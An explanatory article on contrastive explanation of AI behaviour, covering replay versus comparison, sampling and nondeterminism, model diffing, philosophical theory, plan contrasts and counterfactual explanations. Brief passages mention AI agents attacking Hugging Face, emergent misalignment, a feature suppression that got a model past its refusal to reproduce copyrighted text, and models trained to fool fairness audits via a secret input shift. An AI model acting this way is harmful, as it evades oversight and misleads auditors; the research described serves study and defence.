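# Explaining AI behaviour by comparison: contrastive questions, changed inputs and model differences

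## Asking why by comparison instead of by replay

Contrastive explanation accounts for what an AI system did by comparing it with a case that came out differently. The more familiar method, explanation by replay, goes through the recorded steps that led to the outcome, in order. Both apply to large language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece, and to agents, which run such a model in a loop so that it can call software tools, read the results and act again.

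Suppose a shop's customer-support agent granted a refund for a late parcel last month but refuses what looks like the same request this month. A replay of the refusal would show that the agent read the message, fetched the refund policy, looked up the order and politely declined. That account is accurate, but it may not tell the manager why the agent refused, since the agent probably did much the same before granting the earlier refund. The manager could instead compare the two cases to find what differed. Perhaps the refused order was 34 days old and the granted one 12. Or perhaps the two requests match in everything relevant but the supplier swapped the model in between, in which case last month's model would still grant this month's request.

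To explain by comparison, we read "why?" as short for "why P rather than Q?", which philosophers call a contrastive question. P, the fact, is what happened (the refusal), and Q, the foil, is the alternative the questioner has in mind (the refund). On Peter Lipton's account, the answer should cite a difference between the two and can leave out whatever they share. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) adapted this account to AI.

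### What a replay is good for

Questions about sequence, timing and responsibility need the record, because comparison with a second case cannot settle them. Examples are whether the agent checked the order before or after it refused, and which of several agents issued the credit and when. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a tool for recording agent runs, lists "What exactly did the agent do?" first among the questions that follow an incident, and whether anyone could have tampered with the log second.

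Raw records are hard to read, though. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that turns them into step-by-step reports. It splits the user's goal into small requirements. For each requirement, at each step, it notes whether the agent next acts as if the requirement is settled, and whether the agent's own notes or a tool's output support that. A refund agent that declared an order too old without looking up the date would get the label "ungrounded". Human annotators rebuilt a sample of the records by hand as a reference. On 12 runs of one agent design, the pipeline recovered on average 90% of what the annotators had written down, while a language model asked to fill in the same form in one go recovered under 8%. On eight runs from an outside dataset, the pipeline recovered 64%. Vineis and colleagues note that their reports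 do not judge whether the agent's final answer was right.

A record alone also can't show which step mattered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, gives the example of a log that shows an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. The survey concludes that without re-running the agent, a record can be used to reconstruct what happened but doesn't support counterfactual claims, which are about what would have happened otherwise. The refund log records a policy lookup, an order date and a customer's anger. To learn which of these would have turned the answer from no to yes if it had been different, someone has to change it and run the agent again.

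The term "replay" can be confusing because the engineering literature uses it both for going through a record and for running the recorded case again. Going through the record produces no new evidence about alternatives, but running the case again produces a second case to compare with the first.

Comparison can establish that the age of the order made the difference without showing when the agent read the date or whether a human approved the refusal. A serious investigation will therefore usually include both comparison and replay. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the research organisation METR called for independent investigations in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. Reading logs requires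 neither kind of access, but testing a suspected cause by comparison requires at least the ability to run the model.

### Five things to compare with

| Comparison | What stays fixed | The question, for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Another output | The model and the input | Why did the model write a refusal rather than an approval? |
| Another input | The model and its settings | Would it have paid if the order had been newer? |
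| Another run | The task, and as much of the set-up as possible | Where did the run that failed part from the run that worked? |
| An earlier version | The input and the surrounding software | What did the update change? |
| Another model | The input and the surrounding software | Is the refusal peculiar to this model? |

When the comparison is with another output, the model doesn't need to produce a second answer. The foil is hypothetical. The model never wrote the approval, but the analyst can still ask what in the input pushed it towards one wording and away from the other. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applies this idea to speech translation, asking which parts of a recording led a system to translate "curious" as the feminine *curiosa* instead of the masculine *curioso*. The contrast limits the question to gender, since "why *curiosa*?" alone would also cover why the system chose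 a word meaning "curious".

For the other four, the analyst compares two cases that both actually occurred. When the comparison is with another input, the analyst usually creates a counterfactual input by altering the real one, then checks whether the output changes. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) has models pick a candidate and name a fact missing from a rejected rival's profile. The experimenter then adds that fact to the rival's profile and asks the model again.

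When an agent succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next, as often happens, the natural comparison is between the two runs. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents a system that works out which steps in a run depended on which others and lines up several runs by those dependencies. Its developers report finding workflow patterns that nobody could recover from the raw sequential logs. However, they call the work preliminary and have no benchmark with known right answers to check it against.

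Anyone who maintains an AI system is likely to have wanted to compare it with an earlier version. *NovaFabric* describes an imagined engineer with this problem: "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday." The remedy is to record enough of each run to repeat it later. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record format for this purpose, which lets a developer rerun a past case with a different model or prompt and compare the results without touching live systems.

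Model diffing means comparing two models to find and describe systematic differences in their behaviour or internals. The term comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. The two models can be successive versions or unrelated. Models from different developers may differ in training data, size, design and many other ways, so comparing them can show that only one has a particular behaviour, but rarely shows where that behaviour came from.

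### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in front of it, each layer of the model computes a long vector of numbers, the activation. From the activation at the last position in the final layer, the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

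$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator sets the temperature *T*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic with a refund agent that has four possible next moves, each simplified to a single token. Their made-up logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the agent denies roughly one request in fifty by chance, with the same model and the same customer. The chance of a denial rises to about 8% at temperature 2 and falls to about 0.1% at temperature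 0.5. The consequences can grow because a different token can mean a different tool call, which returns a different result, which the model then reads before choosing its next move.

Dividing one probability by another removes the sum at the bottom of the formula:

$$\ln\frac{p_P}{p_Q} = \frac{z_P - z_Q}{T}$$

The odds of the fact against the foil depend only on the gap between their logits. The logit for looking up the order is 3.5 higher than the logit for denying it, which gives odds of about 33 to 1 at temperature 1, whatever the logits of the other two moves. The logit gap is therefore convenient for explaining why a model produced one output rather than another.

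The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

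The answers differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of addition. This shifts the logits slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that answers can also differ when requests are sent one at a time, if the server reuses stored work from text it has already processed.

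### Changing a model and looking inside it

Developers commonly make a new version of a model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model (the base model) further on a smaller set of data. For example, the shop's supplier might fine-tune a general model on transcripts of support calls. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave harmfully in many other situations, which they call emergent misalignment.

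To see what has changed inside a model, one needs units smaller than the whole and more legible than single numbers. A sparse autoencoder supplies them. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation *a* as a sum of a few of them:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \quad \text{with nearly all } f_i = 0$$

Each *d* is a feature, a direction that often matches a concept a person can recognise; *f* is how strongly the feature is present, and *b* is a constant. A feature's label is a guess until someone tests it, usually by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations or removing it while the model runs. In Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), for example, researchers suppressed one feature in an OpenAI model, and the model then tried to write out copyrighted text that it normally refused to provide. Steering is itself a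 comparison between a model and the same model with one direction altered.

Comparing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies other models' text. These judges also make errors. Vineis and colleagues used one to rate their short narratives but did not use it to check full reports against long records, because they could not assume that it would judge these faithfully.

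Methods for finding differences between models are also hard to score, because nobody has a complete list of the real differences. Researchers get around this by deliberately training a model to do something odd, such as refusing refunds to customers who mention a particular brand, and then checking whether the method finds it. Success on these planted behaviours doesn't establish how well the method finds differences that arose by accident.

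### Three questions to put to any comparison

The comparison case has to be well chosen. Comparing a refused refund for a late parcel with a granted refund for a broken kettle will produce a difference, but probably not a useful one. Some researchers use a rule to choose the comparison. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses wrong answers, starts at the token where the model went wrong and searches the model's ten highest-scoring candidates for one that would plausibly have led to a more correct continuation. If none is suitable, the researchers check the top ten candidates of a stronger model from the same family, and if that also fails, they pick a comparison token by hand. Someone applying this rule still has to judge what counts as plausible.

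A comparison isolates a cause only if nothing else changed. Adding a fact to a candidate's profile also makes the profile longer, and length alone might sway a model. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* therefore includes a control, an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place. Unintended changes are harder to see in deployed services, because providers may silently put a new version behind an unchanged model name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. Software outside the model can matter as well. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites an earlier study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A manager who blames the refusal on a new model should first check whether the refund policy in the database has also changed since last month.

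A difference suggests a real change only if it is larger than the noise floor, which is the difference found when a system is compared with itself. The noise floor can be high. The most common of the 80 Feynman answers appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so one answer from an "old" model and one from a "new" model would differ in wording more than nine times in ten even if the two were the same model. Counting results over many runs helps. If an agent denies 2% of requests by chance, one denial is weak evidence of a change, but 20 denials in 100 runs of the same request would be hard to attribute to chance.

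The floor also varies from prompt to prompt. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs on different hardware and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A floor measured on easy requests will therefore be too low for borderline ones, and a disputed refund is quite likely to be borderline.

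## What the theory says a contrast can explain

Peter Lipton's account of contrastive questions is based on the Difference Condition, a rule he published in 1990. As Miller quotes it, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing "a causal difference between P and not-Q". This difference consists of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ...". The history of not-Q is what actually happened in the case where Q did not come about.

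Suppose two ferns live in one room, in the same soil and with the same meagre watering. The fern on the windowsill dies and the fern on the shelf survives. Why did the windowsill fern die rather than the shelf fern? Direct sun meets the condition because it helped to kill the windowsill fern, and the corresponding event, direct sun on the shelf fern, never happened. Meagre watering probably helped to kill the windowsill fern too, but the shelf fern got just as little water, so the watering doesn't explain why one died rather than the other.

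The answer changes with the foil. Why did the windowsill fern die this summer rather than survive, as it did last summer? If it got the same sun last summer but its owner watered it daily then, the answer is now the change in watering rather than the sun. Both answers are correct, but neither fully explains the fern's death.

David Lewis had proposed a similar test in 1986, which asks for an event in the history of P that would not have been part of the history of Q, if Q had happened. His example was that he went to Melbourne in 1979, rather than to Oxford, because Monash University invited him. If Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne. It would fail Lipton's test, as it should, because the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford,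 would also have happened.

### Whether the contrast adds anything

A critic named Temple argued that the contrast is only a way of speaking. Someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" already accepts that P happened and Q did not, so the question amounts to "why P and not-Q?", an ordinary request to explain a compound fact. Lipton replied that the compound fact is harder to explain because it requires explaining both P and not-Q, whereas people can answer the contrastive question without knowing most of the causes of either.

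Miller illustrates the reply with a toy program that labels pictures of arthropods by their legs, stinger, eyes and wings. Someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can say why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly", since a fly has two. They can do this without knowing the full cause of the label "bee".

Lipton also described the contrastive question as a request to explain P on the assumption that either P or Q was going to happen. Miller argues that the two readings coincide in his framework. With Lipton's assumption, Temple has a point when the foil is simply that P did not happen. "Either P or Q" is then always true, so the assumption rules nothing out, and "Why did the agent refuse rather than not refuse?" is no narrower than "Why did the agent refuse?"

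People who ask why something happened often have other cases in mind. The philosopher Hesslow gave the example of a barn fire started by a dropped cigarette. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay, but most people accept the cigarette as the explanation because they are tacitly comparing this barn with other barns that have oxygen and dry hay and do not burn.

### Two kinds of question in one small model

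Miller restated the Difference Condition using structural causal models, which Halpern and Pearl developed. In such a model, some variables take their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that computes its value. To find out what would have happened if a variable had had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recomputes everything that depends on it.

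In this setting, a value *X* = *x* is an actual cause of P if it meets these conditions:

- *X* had the value *x*, and P happened.
- P would not have happened if *X* had taken some other value, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values.
- *X*, which can be several variables at once, includes none that the test could do without.

For example, a refund agent can be described with three variables: the age of the order, whether the customer has a receipt, and the decision. The following table gives the equation for the decision.

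| Order | Receipt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | Yes | Refund |
| Recent | No | Ask for proof of purchase |
| Old | Yes | Voucher |
| Old | No | Refuse |

A customer with an old order and no receipt gets a refusal. Both facts cause the refusal, since changing either would change the decision.

Miller's first type of question, "why P rather than Q?", compares one real case with a hypothetical foil. The answer is a pair of different values for the same variable. One value helped to cause P, and the other would have helped to cause Q in some hypothetical case that the model allows. For example, the agent refused rather than offer a voucher because the customer had no receipt, and a voucher requires one. The age of the order is also a cause of the refusal, but it isn't part of this answer because people with old orders can get vouchers too. If the foil is asking for proof, the answer is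 the age of the order rather than the missing receipt. If the foil is a refund, the answer includes both facts.

"Why P but Q?" is about two real cases. Suppose another customer, also with an old order, had a receipt and got a voucher. Why did the agent refuse one customer but give the other a voucher? The answer is again the receipt. In Miller's bee-and-fly example, the two types of question also have the same answer. With a hypothetical foil, though, the explainer must work out which case would have produced a voucher, and there may be several, whereas with two real customers the second case is already on file.

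Comparing a current model with an earlier one belongs to this second type, and Miller gives it as an example. Suppose the supplier updates the agent so that it refuses every old order, with or without a receipt. A customer with an old order and a receipt sends the same request to both versions. The earlier version offers a voucher and the new one refuses. The order's age and the receipt are identical, so neither can explain the difference. Only the equation for the decision has changed. Miller's general definition therefore allows an answer to include equations as well as values.

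That works for a table with four rows. Miller assumes that the explainer already knows the causal model and only has to choose what to tell someone who doesn't. But nobody has a language model's equations in a form a person could cite. "The function from input to output changed" is true of almost any update, so it doesn't help the manager. A useful answer needs smaller units, such as features.

### Keeping the background in view

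Lipton's rule leaves out whatever the two cases share. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, in *Why this and not that?*, keep the shared part but separate it from the difference. Their framework takes two cases described in logic, *S* and *S′*, where *S* has property φ and *S′* has property ψ. It looks for three formulas: θ and θ′ for what differs, and χ for the common background. They must satisfy

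$$S \models \theta \wedge \chi \models \varphi \wedge \neg\psi \qquad\text{and}\qquad S' \models \theta' \wedge \chi \models \neg\varphi \wedge \psi$$

where ⊨ means "logically implies", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Among the solutions, the framework picks the one with the shortest total length and breaks ties in favour of the longest background.

One of their examples amounts to a puzzle about three switches. In the first case, switches *p* and *q* are on and *r* is off, so exactly two are on. In the second, only *p* is on. The question is why two switches are on in the first case but only one in the second. The difference is that *q* is on in the first case and off in the second, and the background is that *p* is on and *r* is off in both. The explanation needs the background because "*q* is on" does not by itself imply that exactly two switches are on. For the two customers with old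 orders, the receipt is the difference and the age of the order is the background. An explanation that mentioned only the receipt could mislead a customer into thinking that a receipt always earns a voucher.

Geibinger and colleagues also treat the question with one real case and a hypothetical foil. They find that it can be answered with either the shortest reasons or the smallest change, and that the two can differ. Their example is a large bird with a beak pouch, a white body and webbed feet, which a classifier labels a pelican. To count as a seagull, a bird must have no pouch, be small, and have either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The smallest change is to remove the pouch and make the bird small, since it already has the white body and webbed feet. The shortest reasons for "seagull", however, are no pouch, small size and a grey wing, which would mean changing a third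 thing. Someone who wants a different decision next time needs the smallest change, while someone trying to learn the classifier's rules may prefer the shortest reasons.

Finding these answers is computationally hard even for simple logical classifiers. Geibinger and colleagues prove that the main versions of the problem are complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP, which contains many familiar hard puzzles.

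### Contrasts that a planner can compute

Automated planning is a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The program can also work out the alternative rather than leave it hypothetical. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) built a system that does this for any planner using a standard planning language.

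Their running example is a warehouse with six shelves and two robots, Tom and Jerry. One pallet must go from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before it can receive a pallet, and no two robots may be in the same place. In the original plan Tom sets up the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.003 time units. An explanation then goes through five stages:

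1. The user asks a question. Tom passes shelf 6 early on, so the user asks why Tom does not load the pallet there.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint: Tom must load that pallet at shelf 6.
3. The system writes the constraint into a copy of the planning problem. It adds a marker that only this action can switch on, and makes the marker part of the goal.
4. The planner solves the altered problem. The new plan takes 23.502 time units.
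5. The system shows the two plans side by side and highlights the actions that differ.

The user can then ask about the new plan, which adds a further constraint, and carry on until satisfied.

Comparing the two plans shows why the user's idea takes longer. A robot can't set up a shelf while it holds a pallet, so Tom goes to shelf 1 to set it up, returns to shelf 6 for the pallet and travels to shelf 1 again. Meanwhile, Jerry waits about 11 time units at shelf 5 with the other pallet, because Tom's trips keep shelf 6 from being free. The interface highlights changed actions, but Krarup and colleagues leave the user to work out the causal structure. By Lipton's standard, the system provides the material for an explanation but doesn't pick out the causes. Some participants in their later trial asked for what was missing, the logic behind the choice of an action.

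The planner can also satisfy a constraint in a useless way. When the question was why Tom did not set up shelf 4, the planner sent him to set it up and then carried on with the original plan. The user learns little from this about whether shelf 4 could have been useful.

Krarup and colleagues evaluated the approach in three ways. They first checked whether people ask contrastive questions about plans, as Miller had concluded from a survey of more than 250 papers on human explanation. Fifteen people watched animations of three plans and wrote down 168 questions. The researchers classed 89.9% of these as contrastive questions about the plan, but this is a generous count because they supplied the foil when a participant had left it out. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why the plan included some action, with "rather than not including it" as the foil. Only 35 contrasted one action with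 another specific action. Temple's objection has some force when the foil only negates the action, but the planner avoids it by working out a complete plan without the action.

The second test measured speed. The researchers generated questions at random for 12 planning problems, which gave 840 constrained problems. The planner failed to solve 86 of these in the time allowed, usually three minutes. For the rest, the median extra delay was under four seconds for each of the 12 original problems.

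On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals. One constraint cut about 85 time units from a 256-unit plan. In such a case there is no good reason why the planner chose P rather than Q, because its search missed the better plan. A system that always justified the first plan would have misled the user.

In the third test, 20 volunteers used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Those who saw highlighted differences rated their satisfaction with the explanations at a median of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for those who saw the same two plans without highlighting. Both groups saw an alternative plan, so the result is evidence for the highlighting but not much evidence about the value of contrast itself. The study also did not directly test understanding, which is a stronger measure than satisfaction.

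### When nobody states the foil

The warehouse system avoids ambiguity by having users build their question from set options, which fixes the foil. In conversation, people leave the foil out. The standard example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was supposedly asked why he robbed banks and answered, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

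Besch and Gerstenberg's *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* examines how listeners usually work out which contrast a questioner means. In the study, 200 people read 15 short stories. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The question could mean why Sally rather than Frank, why open it rather than leave it shut, or why the window rather than the air conditioning. One group of participants chose what the questioner meant. The other groups judged the same alternatives without seeing the question. Of these, one judged what could happen next, before learning what Sally did; another judged which alternative was closest to what happened; and a third judged what could have happened instead.

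The last of these, which the researchers call hindsight expectation, predicted the chosen foil best, accounting for 67% of the variation in choices, against 37% for closeness and 33% for prior expectation. The researchers' explanation is that the outcome provides information. If only Frank wants cooler air, one might expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, a listener can infer that she wanted to cool the room, perhaps as a favour, and the puzzle becomes why she did not use the more effective air conditioning. Hindsight and prior expectation were closely correlated (0.86), so the evidence that they are separate factors is weaker than the evidence that hindsight predicts choices better. Participants also chose from three written options, which removes a cue that speakers rely on, because stressing "Sally" in the question would reveal the foil.

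Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, all older than today's leading systems. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most popular human foil in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two smaller models chose it in 6 and 5, about as many as expected from guessing. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead did not reliably predict the foils they picked. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why.

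When several foils are possible, guessing the wrong one can produce an answer that is true but useless. The refund table gives a different answer for each of its three foils, so telling a customer who expected a voucher that the order was old doesn't explain why they didn't get one.

Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, discuss a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio. Its owner asks why. "Because the cake must stay cool" is correct, but the owner knows that already and probably means "rather than in the fridge". The useful answer is that the cake doesn't fit. They consider three ways to deal with the missing foil:

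- The robot can ask what the owner expected.
- It can predict the foil from a model of the owner's knowledge or from data on many past situations.
- It can skip the foil and report whichever part of its reasoning is most likely to be news to the owner, judging from a memory of their earlier interactions.

Spillner and colleagues favour the third. They argue that a surprised user must disagree with, or not know, something in the robot's chain of reasoning, and that this is the explanation whatever the user expected. The argument suits the case they work out, a robot that reasons from an explicit list of facts and rules, but a language model has no such list to search. For a support agent, asking "what did you expect instead?" takes one extra message and is much less likely to go wrong.

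### Where a contrast gives the wrong answer or none

Some outcomes are overdetermined, meaning that either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the shop scraps its vouchers and refuses anyone whose order is old or who has no receipt. If a customer has both problems, the agent refuses, and it still refuses if an investigator changes only the date or adds only a receipt. Testing one fact at a time would suggest that neither matters. Miller gives a similar example, a checking program that passes a picture if either the classifier's label or the human annotation is "unknown". When both are unknown, changing only one leaves the result at "pass". Under the formal definition, the two facts together count as one cause. An experimenter can likewise change facts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A request with 20 facts has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

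A contrastive explanation leaves out causes common to both cases by design, as it leaves out oxygen in the barn fire. This suits a curious questioner but can hinder someone trying to fix a system. Suppose a typing error in the shop's policy has cut the refund period from 60 days to 30. Comparing the refused 34-day-old order with the granted 12-day-old one correctly identifies age as the relevant difference, but it can't reveal the error, because the agent read the same faulty policy both times. Comparing the refusal with a case from before the error would reveal it. Likewise, a flaw shared by an old model and its successor produces no difference between them, so a comparison that finds no problems is not evidence that either version is sound.

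Sometimes the foil could not have happened under any circumstances. Miller points out that there is then no contrastive cause to find, and the right response is to say so. In practice, impossibility can be hard to establish. When the warehouse planner finds no plan that meets the user's constraint, no such plan may exist, or the planner may have run out of time.

The opposite mistake is to assume that any difference is a cause. Two refund requests differ in order number, customer name, hour of the day and many other ways, but the Difference Condition admits only differences that are causes. An investigator can use Miller's equations to check which ones are, but without the equations has to change each candidate and run the system again.

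Differences inside a model can also have no effect on a given input. In one of Miller's examples, one version of a model sets a variable to the larger of two inputs, max(*P*, *Q*), and another version copies *P*. When *P* is 1 and *Q* is 0, both versions give 1, so the difference between the equations doesn't affect the variable. It would do so only on an input where *Q* is larger than *P*.

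## Experiments that change one input to the same model

An investigator who doesn't have a model's equations can still change the input and run the model again. Researchers do this systematically in two main ways. In counterfactual explanation, they look for a small change to an input that would flip a classifier's decision. In activation patching, they run a language model on two prompts and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, to find where in the network the difference between the prompts takes effect.

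### Searching for the smallest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a way to tell people why an automated system turned them down without having to describe how the system works. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if her income had been £45,000. This answers Miller's first type of question, with the loan as the foil.

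The explanation comes from solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the real input, *x′* is the altered one, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered input and *y′* is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalizes missing that score, and the second, the distance *d* between the two inputs, penalizes changing too much. The weight λ sets how heavily a miss counts relative to the distance. In practice, the software solves for *x′*, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

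Suppose a bank computes a score as 2 × income − 3 × debt and approves loans at 5 or above. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 scores 2. She could reach 5 by raising her income by 1.5 or cutting her debt by 1. The nearest passing point by straight-line distance is 0.83 away and changes both, raising income by 0.46 and cutting debt by 0.69. A search that minimises this distance plus λ times the squared gap between the score and 5 would stop at a score of 4.86 with λ = 1 and 4.99 with λ = 10, both of which are still refusals.

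The answer depends on how distance is measured. One alternative is to add up the sizes of the changes to each variable. Wachter and colleagues recommend a version that first divides each change by the variable's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values typically lie from the median. A change in a variable whose values vary widely then counts for less.

| Distance | Nearest passing change |
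|---|---|
| Straight line | Income up 0.46 and debt down 0.69 |
| Sum of the changes | Debt down 1 |
| Sum of the changes, where incomes vary twice as much as debts | Income up 1.5 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, so the "reason" for the refusal depends partly on a choice made by whoever wrote the search.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They searched for input changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search with plain squared distance returned a grade-point average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum, and an exam score of 20.6. With the weighted distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score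 rose to 34.9.

In the same test, the answers for both Black students in the sample changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues point out that race may still matter when an answer leaves it unchanged, because the answer describes only some of what the decision depends on. For example, "Cut your debt to 1" doesn't mention income, although income counts towards the score.

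### Valid answers that may be no use

Every point on the line 2 × income − 3 × debt = 5 would get the applicant her loan. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists the usual criteria for choosing among such answers, including closeness, few changes, changes the person can actually make, and resemblance to real cases. It also describes a filter that discards an answer if another is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. If the criteria in the loan example are a small change in income and a small change in debt, the filter keeps every option from changing only income to changing only debt, so someone still has to choose. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that the number of criteria also makes it hard to compare the search methods.

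The nearest input that changes a model's output may be one that would never occur. *CounterFlow* (2026) points out that searching for the nearest input with a different label is also a way to make an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a classifier. The smallest change to a photograph that turns "cat" into "dog" may be a faint pattern of pixels that no person would notice or accept as a reason. Wachter and colleagues knew of this problem and thought more research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images.

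Newer methods also require the answer to resemble real data, which usually means giving up something else. *P²CE* (2026) notes that a plausible answer may be further from the original input than the nearest answer. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) found a trade-off among flipping the decision, staying close to the original and staying plausible, and its own method gives up some closeness. Two of the earlier methods it tested often flipped nearly every decision but flipped fewer than 70% on certain datasets, and a third flipped none on some datasets.

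Searching for a changed input that flips a model's decision now works well on ordinary tables of data. *DASH* (2026) tested methods on 9,000 queries about neural networks trained on four tabular datasets. Its new method found an input that flipped the decision 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.1% and 45.9% for two earlier methods. When both the new method and the weaker earlier one succeeded, the earlier method's input was more often closer to the original. These figures don't measure whether the applicant could make the suggested changes.

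Acting on the explanation can fail because the search treats income and debt as independent. If the applicant sells her delivery van to cut her debt to 1, her income might drop to 3.5, and her score would be only 4. Wachter and colleagues chose this simplification deliberately. Accurate causal models of people's lives are hard to build, and an applicant who only wants to check whether the bank has her data right doesn't need one. A later section covers user studies that test whether such explanations help the people who get them.

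The bank may also retrain its model before the applicant reapplies. The nearest answer lies on the approval line, so a small update to the model can make it fail. If the weights moved from 2 and −3 to 1.9 and −3.1, an applicant who had raised her income to 5.5 would score 4.25 and be refused again. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes methods for finding answers that are likely to still work after retraining, or that hold for every model within a set range of weights. Answers with this safety margin generally require a larger change from the applicant.

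### Models built to mislead the search

An auditor can use counterfactual explanations to check whether a model treats two groups alike, by comparing how much the inputs of rejected members of each group would have to change for them to be approved. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that pass this check but still favour one group.

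The trick works because many searches start at the real input and improve the objective in small steps, so they can stop at a local optimum and miss a much better answer elsewhere. Slack and colleagues designed the model so that searches from ordinary inputs end far from where they started, but adding a small secret shift to the input makes them end close by. In their loan example, adding half a year to a man's age led the search to a much easier route to approval.

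They tried this with four search methods on two datasets, one on credit risk and one on violent crime in US communities. With Wachter's method on the crime data, the average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.7 for communities with a Black majority and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would see almost no disparity. With the secret shift, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8. Across all combinations of method and dataset, the shift reduced the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1, and the models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

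Three defences partly worked. When the search started from a randomly nudged input, the secret shift reduced the distance by a factor of only 1.2, though the model trained under that condition was less accurate (75% against 81%). Searching over fewer variables and using a smaller model also weakened the manipulation, but the smaller model's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. The attack assumes that the model's owner knows which search the auditor will run, which Slack and colleagues consider realistic because agencies often publish their tests.

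They also called for searches that can guarantee the best answer. *P²CE* partly meets this need by searching a grid of possible answers and ruling out whole regions at a time, so its result doesn't depend on where a step-by-step search stops. Such a search should be harder to fool in this way. But the auditor still has to choose which distance to use, and a model's owner could argue for whichever one makes the model look fair.

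### The reference behind an attribution score

Attribution scores measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Many attribution methods do this by comparing the input with a reference input, which serves as the foil.

Under the loan formula, the rejected applicant scores 2. If the reference is someone with the same debt but an income of 6, who scores 6, income accounts for the whole shortfall of 4. If the reference is instead someone with the same income but a debt of 0.5, who scores 6.5, debt accounts for the whole shortfall of 4.5. Both explanations pass the standard completeness check, which requires the contributions to add up to the difference in output. The check therefore can't show which reference is right.

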